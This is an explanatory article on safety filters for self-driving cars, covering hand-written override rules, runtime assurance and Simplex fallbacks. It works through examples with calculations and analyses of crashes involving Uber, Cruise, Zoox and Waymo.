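# Safety filters for self-driving cars: override rules, runtime assurance and formal verification

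## What a safety filter does in a self-driving car

A safety filter is a layer of software in a self-driving car. It sits between the planner, which proposes where the car should go next and how fast, and the steering, brakes and motor. The filter checks each proposal before the car carries it out. If a proposal fails the check, the filter changes it or replaces it with another command. The planner has to make progress, obey traffic law and give passengers a tolerable ride, while the filter only has to keep the car out of situations that end in a crash.

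### One planning cycle

A self-driving car runs the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings, and perception software turns their data into a list of objects. The list gives each object's position, speed, heading and class, such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.

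Next, the planning software usually picks a route to the destination, then a manoeuvre such as following or changing lane, then a trajectory, which is a series of positions with times attached (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025, *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*). Newer systems often merge these steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that turn sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and throttle commands, with every part trained for the final driving task.

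Suppose the planner proposes to hold 45 mph in the right lane while the object list shows a cyclist drifting into that lane. The filter compares the proposed trajectory with the cyclist's predicted path and finds that they overlap two seconds from now. It can replace the proposal with a braking trajectory or lower the speed just enough to remove the overlap. A controller turns the resulting trajectory into steering and brake commands, and the next cycle starts from new sensor data.

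Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes such an arrangement for an open-source driving system. One or more planners supply candidate trajectories. A "safety gate" removes any that exceed the vehicle's limits, cross a forbidden map boundary or fail a check at traffic lights or crosswalks, and a ranking step picks from the rest. The developers want the gate because learned planners are black boxes. Version 2.0.0 includes this code but does not launch it yet. An older check, the planning validator, runs even when the user selects the learned planner, according to Autoware's planning guide. By default, the validator is only a monitor that reports an error and passes the bad trajectory on unchanged, according to Autoware's *Planning Validator*. Users can change the setting to make it a filter, which sends the last valid trajectory instead, with or without a gentle stop.

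### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who builds a safety filter has to decide what counts as unsafe and what the car should do instead, and then justify both decisions to others.

A car can be unsafe before it hits anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, when nothing can prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states in which no collision has happened yet from the smaller set of states in which the car can still avoid one. For a car heading straight at a wall, the smaller set is easy to define. At speed $v$, with maximum braking $a$, the car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it is safe only if the wall is at least that far away. At 45 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared, this is about 29 metres. The set is much harder to define in traffic,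 because other road users move, and any limit on how they might move is itself an assumption.

The replacement command must also be safe. It usually leads to what the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes methods of searching for a trajectory that the car can physically follow, stays within safe states and reaches such a condition in finite time. A filter can keep one of these escape trajectories in reserve and accept a new command only if another exists from where that command would take the car. Otherwise, it uses the one in reserve. As long as the assumptions about the car and the traffic hold, the car always has a safe way to stop.

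Safety filter designs differ most in the reasons for believing they work. For a hand-written override rule, an engineer chooses a dangerous condition, such as an object closer than ten metres, and a fixed action, such as braking. The case for the rule rests on the engineer's judgement and some tests. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, computes minimum distances from speeds and assumed braking limits, and prescribes a response when the car gets closer than the minimum. It comes with a mathematical argument that cars following its rules do not cause collisions. A formally verified filter takes both its unsafe states and its responses from a mathematical model, and is supported by a proof.

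Formal verification means proving that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. These categories overlap. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. Such a proof covers only the model, so someone still has to show that the actual car and road behave as the model assumes.

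### Checking the planner while the car drives

Runtime assurance means using a monitor and a trusted fallback to guard an unverified controller during operation. The controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's state and a map of the terrain, but no information about why the pilot was flying toward the ground.

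A safety filter does not depend on how the main controller works, which makes it attractive when the planner is a neural network. Verification before release has to cover every situation the planner might meet, and Hu and colleagues note that the opacity of learned planners makes formal verification and even ordinary debugging extremely hard. Retraining adds to the difficulty, since a result for one version of the network may not hold for the next. A check during driving has to assess only the planner's current proposal in the current situation, and it can stay the same when the planner changes. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) treats runtime monitoring as a complement to offline verification in cases where offline verification is insufficient.

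The filter still needs verification before release, but it is far smaller than the controller it checks. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno build their filter from components they call enforcers. For each state $s$, the designer specifies a set $\mu(s)$ of safe commands. A command is safe if it leads to a state from which another safe command exists. If the proposed command is in $\mu(s)$, the enforcer passes it; if not, the enforcer substitutes a command from the set. Hobbs and colleagues add a second aim of staying as close to the original command as safety permits.

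De Niza and colleagues tried this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence, and they ran into a problem with timing. Their check ran on a general-purpose logic solver, and they could never guarantee an upper limit on how long it would take. When it took too long, a second enforcer, whose only job was to issue a "hover" command just before the deadline, kept the drone inside the fence. Cars face the same constraint, with less room for error. At 45 mph a car covers two metres in a tenth of a second, so a correct verdict that arrives late can be useless. (A car also has no equivalent of hovering, which matters below.)

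The planner's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller, and that guarantees derived from a model fail when the real system differs significantly from it. In a self-driving car, the filter may be small, but it often uses the same object list as the planner, and large learned perception models produce that list. Even a perfectly verified filter will allow a path that crosses a pedestrian who is missing from the list. Guan and colleagues still count runtime safety assurance among the open problems of learned driving.

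### Cars that work as designed and still crash

Much of traditional automotive safety engineering deals with malfunctions. The European Commission defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, points out that "the most Functionally Safe vehicle in the world can still crash" if its decision logic is bad. It uses "nominal safety" for the safety of decisions when hardware and software run without error. The European regulation uses a somewhat wider category, operational safety, which also covers missed detections, fog and foreseeable mistakes by other road users.

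A real crash illustrates the first of these distinctions. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the driving system logged no sensor or system failures on that trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and at each switch it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it predicted that she was standing still or, when a classification lasted for a moment, that she was travelling along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

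The software dropped an object's history when it reclassified the object, as the developers had written it to do, and nothing had malfunctioned. When the system detected an emergency, about 22 metres remained, judging by the recorded speeds, but the car needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's own braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The car had therefore left the set of safe states before any emergency logic started.

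Safety filters mainly address bad decisions by a working machine. Functional safety still applies to the filter itself, because it is also software that can have bugs, running on a computer that can lose power.

### False and missed interventions

Uber's crash also shows how a precaution against false alarms can delay braking in a real emergency. When the system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it began one second of "action suppression", holding back braking while it re-checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert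 and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

A filter makes a false intervention when it acts even though the planner's proposal was safe, and a missed intervention when it fails to act on an unsafe proposal. For a given set of sensors and predictions, making the filter quicker to act generally reduces missed interventions but increases false ones. Uber put heavy emphasis on avoiding false interventions and relied on a human to catch the missed ones, but that safeguard failed.

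How to strike the balance depends on who is affected by each error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening does almost no harm, with the F-16 system, where one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and set the recovery to start so late that an alert pilot would already have acted. A driverless car has no pilot who might get annoyed and switch the system off, and a false intervention partly affects the people around the car.

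NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation into the robotaxi company, found that hard braking by Zoox's driving system contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2025), triggers included a motorcyclist closing fast from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox conceded that its software may have wrongly anticipated a collision, and it had updated the whole fleet by November 2024. A year later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox reported that its cars might cross a lane line near an intersection and stop in front of oncoming traffic, though no collision had resulted. These documents concern the driving system as a whole and do not attribute the problems to a separate filter, but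 they are evidence against any filter that can only brake. Braking helps with an obstacle ahead, but it can cause harm when a motorcycle is close behind and can leave the car stopped in the path of oncoming traffic.

A safety filter can also prevent a car from finishing its trip. Counting missed interventions doesn't reveal this problem, because a car that never moves has none. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that work on filtering has focused much less on whether the vehicle can still finish its trip than on collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres.

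### The conditions behind a safety claim

Every number in a filter is valid only for some range of conditions. If a slippery road halves the available braking, the 29 metres from earlier become 58. Developers therefore state an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Uber's test cars in Tempe, for example, could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph. They could do so by day or night and on dry or wet roads, but not on highways, in heavy rain or on accumulated snow. A filter's guarantee based on dry or wet asphalt does not hold on ice, so something other than the filter has to keep the car off it.

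A safety case ties such pieces together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which rest on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft rules, explains that the manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has identified and reduced the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must keep monitoring performance after the cars are on the road. A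 proof about a filter can be evidence in a safety case, but it is not enough by itself, because the regulators' standard applies to the whole car in traffic, including its perception and its planner.

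## Hand-written override rules and how they fail

The simplest safety filter is a list of override rules, each pairing a condition with an action. Whether the list keeps the car safe depends on how well an engineer chose the conditions, the numbers in them and the order of the rules.

### A filter with five rules

A condition usually compares a measured quantity with a threshold. One common quantity is time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Several conditions can hold at once, so the list also needs an order of priority. Here is an invented example:

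| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car has hit something | Pull over to the edge of the road and stop |
| 2 | Time to collision with an object ahead is under 2 s | Brake at 8 m/s² |
| 3 | A pedestrian is on a crosswalk ahead | Stop before the crosswalk |
| 4 | The traffic light is red | Stop at the line |
| 5 | An ambulance, fire engine or bus is stuck behind the car | Move out of its way |

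On each planning cycle, the filter works down the list and carries out the first action whose condition holds. If no condition holds, it passes on the planner's command unchanged. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a green light, the planner proposes to keep going, and a pedestrian is on a crosswalk 30 metres ahead. The car has hit nothing, and the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, so neither the post-collision rule nor the braking rule applies. The crosswalk rule does apply, so the car brakes at 2.4 m/s², which is just enough to stop in 30 metres.

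Rules like these have advantages. They take only a little arithmetic to check, so the filter easily meets its deadline, unlike the logic solver on de Niza and colleagues' drone. A regulator or a lawyer can read them. An engineer who finds a bad threshold can change one number, whereas retraining a learned planner to fix one behaviour may alter others. Investigators can also identify which rule led a car to act as it did, as the NTSB did after Uber's crash in Tempe.

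### A sensible threshold that fires too late

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), 20 metres apart, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The planner in the following car fails to react, so avoiding a crash depends on the rule "brake if time to collision is under 2 seconds".

After $t$ seconds the gap is $20 - 4t^2$ metres and is closing at $8t$ metres per second, so the time to collision is

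$$\frac{20 - 4t^2}{8t}.$$

This falls to 2 seconds at $t = 1$, when the gap is 16 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s. The rule fires, and the follower immediately brakes at 8 m/s². Both cars are now slowing at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 8 m/s and the 16-metre gap closes in two more seconds. At $t = 3$ the follower, travelling at 14 m/s, hits the leader, travelling at 6 m/s.

The rule worked as written, but time to collision assumes that both cars will hold their current speeds, and the leader was braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower can travel only 20 metres before it starts to slow, so it had to react within two-thirds of a second to avoid a crash. At that deadline, the time to collision was still 3.4 seconds.

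Raising the threshold to 3.4 seconds would prevent this crash, but it would also cause unnecessary hard braking in town. Suppose a car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to stop two metres behind a queue. Its time to collision drops below 3.4 seconds when it is still 44 metres away and travelling at 13 m/s, so the rule would make it brake hard. Even the 2-second rule, which acts too late to prevent the highway crash, would trigger during this ordinary stop, at about 7 m/s.

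Adding another rule, such as a minimum time headway, doesn't necessarily help. Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, so a minimum of one second at 30 m/s means a gap of 30 metres. If the follower starts from that distance, the 2-second time-to-collision rule fires later, after about 1.4 seconds, because the larger gap keeps the time to collision high for longer. The follower still hits the leader, at 11 m/s instead of 8. The rule needs to compare the two cars' stopping distances, which is how Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets its minimum gap.

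### Conflicts, missing cases and flicker

Suppose the car is waiting at a red light and an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The red-light rule has priority, so the car stays put and blocks the ambulance. If the engineer gives priority to the rule about making way for ambulances instead, the car drives into the junction even when something is crossing it. A human driver would creep forward if there was room and nobody was coming. An engineer can write that as an exception, but the exception needs a condition ("the junction is clear") with its own thresholds. Five rules make 10 pairs that might conflict, and fifty make 1,225. Formal priority orderings make such conflicts easier to find, but somebody still has to decide which rule should take priority.

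Rules can also miss a case. The crosswalk rule does nothing for a person crossing in the middle of a block. When no rule's condition holds, the filter passes the planner's command without raising an alarm, so its output is the same whether the road is safe or the engineer never thought of the situation.

Noisy measurements can make an override rule switch on and off repeatedly. With a 16-metre gap and a closing speed of 8 m/s, an error of half a metre per second either way moves the estimated time to collision between about 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. A rule that brakes below 2 seconds would therefore brake, release and brake again. Engineers can prevent this by setting a higher threshold for releasing the brakes, such as 3 seconds. They can also require the condition to hold for several cycles before the car acts. This removes many false alarms but delays braking, and a car at 30 m/s travels 30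 metres for each second of delay.

Finally, each condition depends on other software. The crosswalk rule needs a classifier that recognises pedestrians and a map that shows crosswalks. The rule for priority vehicles needs software that judges whether the ambulance is stuck. If another team changes that software, the rule will behave differently even though nobody has edited it.

### SafetyNet: a learned planner with rules as vetoes

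The best-documented road test of such a design is that of SafetyNet, built at Level 5, the self-driving unit that Toyota's Woven Planet bought from Lyft in 2021. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (*SafetyNet*, 2021) trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, then added a rule-based "fallback layer" after it.

The layer runs three groups of checks on each trajectory and rejects it if any check fails. The first group tests whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, with limits on acceleration, curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The second tests whether the car would break the law by running a stop sign or red light, ignoring right of way or leaving the drivable surface. The third tests for likely collisions by checking for overlap with the predicted positions of other road users and for gaps, headways and times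 to collision that are too short.

SafetyNet does not tie each condition to a fixed action. After a rejection, it generates a set of alternatives that follow the lane, some keeping the current speed, some keeping a distance from the car ahead and some making an emergency stop. It puts these through the same checks and picks the survivor closest to the network's original trajectory. This avoids many of the conflicts in the five-rule example, because the rules only veto and never compete to choose the action. (A design like this still needs an answer for the case where every alternative fails.)

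Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed-loop simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that they had kept out of the training data. These are the events per 1,000 simulated miles:

| Event | Network alone | Network with fallback layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The car counted as passive when it was behind the human-driven car's position in the recording and at least 5 m/s slower. Passiveness rose by 29.5%, which the team considered a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. The filter reduced uncomfortable braking by 92%.

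The improvement is large, and many of the faults the filter corrected are ones that simple rules catch well. The network cut corners, and it tended to treat all vehicles as about the same size, so it steered too close to buses. But 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is still one every 217 miles, although the count includes coming within five centimetres of a kerb. The simulation was a fairly easy test for the filter, because other road users could slow down to avoid the car and otherwise kept to their recorded paths. The collision count also measured something close to what the filter itself checks for.

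The remaining failures came partly from missing rules. The layer did not limit how close the car could drive to a lane boundary or fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers. In one simulated case, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not restore a comfortable distance.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. That is far more than an emergency system would normally need, so the rules were a regular part of how the car drove. The road test was far too short to check the simulated collision rate, since at that rate 150 miles would produce less than one collision on average.

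Vitelli and colleagues concluded that the layer makes it safe to deploy even immature networks, trained on less than 50 hours of data, because simulated collisions stayed near zero however little training the network had. The simulations are not enough to support that conclusion, because a worse planner relies on the filter more often and in more unusual situations, where a missing rule is more likely to matter.

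### Uber: waiting for a second opinion

Uber's one-second "action suppression" guarded against false alarms, as does requiring a condition to hold for several cycles. The company had some reason to worry about needless braking. Other drivers rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB, which does not attribute those crashes to false alarms.

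The car hardly braked because of the exact rules in Uber's software. The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator when that second began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software braked hard only if it could avoid a collision without exceeding the same limits.

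Each step has a rationale, but together they left the car almost no way to brake hard in a real emergency. An emergency was defined as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. A second later the car would be closer, so the permitted braking could be enough only if the other road user had moved away or the first estimate had been wrong. Reading the two rules side by side would have revealed this problem without a crash or simulation.

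The jerk limit mattered too, because at 5 m/s³ a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit of 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, braking at once under both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. Yet the Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Braking at that rate would have stopped it in about 21 metres, and about 22 remained. That leaves almost no allowance for brake delay, but it shows how much the outcome depended on limits that Uber had chosen.

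The NTSB also found an earlier gap in the design, which "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". By default, the software ignored an unknown object unless it was directly in the car's path, and it could assume that a bicycle would continue along its lane. These defaults are reasonable for most debris and most bicycles, but they failed for a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

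The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, a narrow override rule for imminent collisions. It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between them if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

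In those simulations, Volvo's braking began 1.4 seconds before the projected impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Slowing the car also gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. So a simple rule that acted immediately would probably have done much better here than Uber's more sophisticated system, which waited. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and allowed its own system to brake up to its limit even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

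### Cruise: the response for a different collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

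Cruise's software worked much like the post-collision rule in the five-rule example, except that it chose a stopping manoeuvre based on how severe it estimated the collision to be. The estimate depended partly on the type of object and the side of the car that was hit. For this pedestrian, a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. A side collision counted as less severe, and the car was to pull over to the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. This was sensible because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash.

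The software used the object's tracked position just before the impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying on the ground, where the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact and instructed the car to pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the wrong impact location was the root cause of the movement, and the map error contributed. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

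Unreliable classification, a common weakness, played no part in the car's second movement. The software had struggled to classify the pedestrian in the seconds before impact, but the designers had written the post-collision rules to treat everything except motor vehicles as a vulnerable person, so the response did not depend on that classification. The response still depended on where the software located the impact.

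Software that watches for malfunctions stopped the car after one rear wheel's rotation drifted out of step with the others, because the body of the pedestrian trapped underneath was resisting the car's motion. Without this software, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent safety analysis. The rule limited the harm by chance, since it was designed to detect mechanical trouble rather than a person under the car.

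Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved at all. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. In effect, the car lacked a rule requiring it to stay still after hitting what may be a person until someone has checked. Exponent similarly judged that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

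The two analyses of the first impact differ more in emphasis than in substance. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it, and that the car might not have been able to either. Koopman stresses Exponent's finding that the car would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the lane. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact.

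Koopman also points to an earlier moment when a crude rule might have done better than the learned software. The pedestrian had first walked across the robotaxi's lane, on a crosswalk but against the signal. During the 2.6 seconds she spent there, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was right about that lane, but she then stopped in the next one, where the other driver hit her. A rule to slow for anyone on a crosswalk ahead, which Koopman notes is close to what California law requires, would have kept the robotaxi further back. It would also slow the car for many pedestrians who are in no danger, so a planner that has to make progress relies on prediction.

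In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that its cars might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

### Waymo: old features, new predictions

Waymo's robotaxis are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In autumn 2025, this led some of them to drive past school buses stopped with red lights flashing or a stop arm extended. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the behaviour to "features" of the driving system. It does not call them hand-written rules, and they may be partly or wholly learned. The case is still relevant because any two components with competing aims can fail in this way.

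The features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. A car would correctly stop for a school bus, but the new predictions sometimes caused it to classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it would then drive on to clear the path.

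The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. With the fix, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Testing only the features Waymo had just edited would have helped little, because the features that misfired were not among them. After a change to prediction, everything that uses the predictions needs to be retested.

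In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Ranking the school bus above other priority vehicles could not have prevented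 this, because the assistant had identified the bus as inactive.

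## Handing control to a simpler, trusted controller

An override rule triggers an action when a condition is met, but it doesn't guarantee that the action will still work at that point. In the highway example, the 2-second rule began braking when braking could no longer prevent the crash. The Simplex architecture derives the condition from the action. Engineers first build a fallback controller and establish the situations in which it can keep the car safe. The planner may drive only while the car remains in one of those situations.

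### Two controllers and a switch

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered Simplex in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while a machine was running.

A Simplex system has three parts: a main controller that performs well but has not been verified, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that decides on each cycle which of the two is in control. In a self-driving car, the main controller is the planner. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving lesson, in which an erratic student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

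Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, make that condition exact. They call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on, with no time limit. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, and let $F(x,u)$ be the state the car reaches if it starts in state $x$ and follows command $u$ for one cycle. The monitor accepts $u$ only if

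$$F(x,u) \in R$$

and the car hits nothing during the cycle itself. If either test fails, the fallback takes over. When the outcome of a command is uncertain, $F$ gives a reachable set, meaning all the states the command might lead to, and the whole set must lie in $R$.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose the car starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is also recoverable, because that is what the monitor checked. If it rejects the command, the fallback takes over from the present state, which is recoverable, so the car stays safe. The same reasoning applies on every later cycle, whatever the planner proposes. (Other researchers have had a computer check a proof of this kind.)

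Finding $R$ is hard. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. Engineers can compute the set in advance, which makes the check fast, but the computation becomes intractable when the situation has many variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted next state. It accepts the command if the simulated trajectory avoids every obstacle and ends somewhere the vehicle can safely remain, such as at a standstill. A few seconds of simulation can then support the claim that the vehicle will stay safe indefinitely, provided that standing still is safe. Longer manoeuvres make the simulation more sensitive to errors. Engineers can allow for this by making $R$ smaller, but the monitor will then reject some safe commands.

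Some versions of this design don't need a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) checks the fallback during operation instead. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the guarantee then depends on keeping a checked escape trajectory in reserve. The fallback can be as complicated as the planner, but the checker must still be correct.

### Why checking the present state is too late

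Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (45 mph), can brake at 7 m/s² and runs one control cycle every 0.1 seconds. It needs 28.6 metres to stop. At 28.7 metres from the wall the car is still in a recoverable state, so a monitor that checks only the present state leaves the planner in control. One cycle later, 26.7 metres remain. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the wall at about 5 m/s (11 mph). A monitor that predicted the state one cycle ahead would have started braking at 28.7 metres, and the car would have stopped just short of the wall.

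Delays make this worse. Suppose each distance measurement is 0.1 seconds old when it reaches the monitor, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. A monitor that predicts one cycle ahead but ignores these delays will accept the planner's command at a measured distance of 30.6 metres, because it calculates that 28.6 metres will remain afterwards, when the car is already at 28.6 metres. The monitor rejects the next command, but by the time the brakes respond only 22.6 metres remain, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s (20 mph).

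The monitor therefore has to include all the time that might pass before the car starts to slow. Here that is $\tau = 0.4$ seconds: 0.1 for the old measurement, 0.1 for the cycle and 0.2 for the brakes. The planner may also be accelerating during that time, at some rate $a$. With braking at rate $b$, the monitor can accept the command only if the measured distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \ge v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

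At constant speed, this distance is 36.6 metres. If the car might be accelerating at 3 m/s², it is 40.3 metres, about 40% more than the car needs just to stop.

### The aviation precedent

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved the student pilot in 2016 had entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began, and starts the recovery when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. The fallback is always to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. Engineers could verify this fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it matches what pilots learn in training.

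The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers used a 1995 study of pilots to set this point at 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground.

This success does not transfer easily to cars. The ground does not move, and a stored map shows where it is. The air above a diving jet is usually empty, so climbing is nearly always safe. A car has no equivalent manoeuvre, because braking can cause a rear-end crash and swerving can cause a crash in the next lane. Other drivers also respond to what the car does. Moving traffic complicates matters even in the air, where a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres instead of one.

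The jet also has a pilot, who remains responsible when the ground-collision system does not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* points out that highly automated cars have no human to fall back on.

### Braking, pulling over or continuing slowly

The simplest fallback for a car is to brake in its lane. This requires little knowledge of the surroundings, but whether it counts as safe depends on the definition. In *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, Phan, Yang and colleagues use "passive safety" for a guarantee that a robot will not collide with anything while it is moving. A car that stops on a motorway an instant before a lorry hits it would meet that definition. A stricter version, "passive friendly safety", also requires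 the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it.

Frequent hard braking can also go along with more collisions. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared two safeguards that could both brake or change lanes, each over about 7,200 simulated kilometres with many dangerous encounters. The first planned for the worst that other drivers might do, so few lane changes counted as safe enough. It braked hard 687 times, and the car had 66 collisions. The second, which was partly learned, changed lanes far more often, braked hard 28 times and had 43 collisions. But engineers use a fallback because they can trust it, and a learned safeguard is harder to verify.

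Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it depends on more assumptions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) uses two layers of fallback. The first changes lanes to reach a chosen stopping place on the shoulder, and is guaranteed to succeed if the surrounding cars hold their speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the second layer takes over and gives up on the stopping place but still avoids collisions. The Cruise crash showed that pulling over also assumes nobody is under the car.

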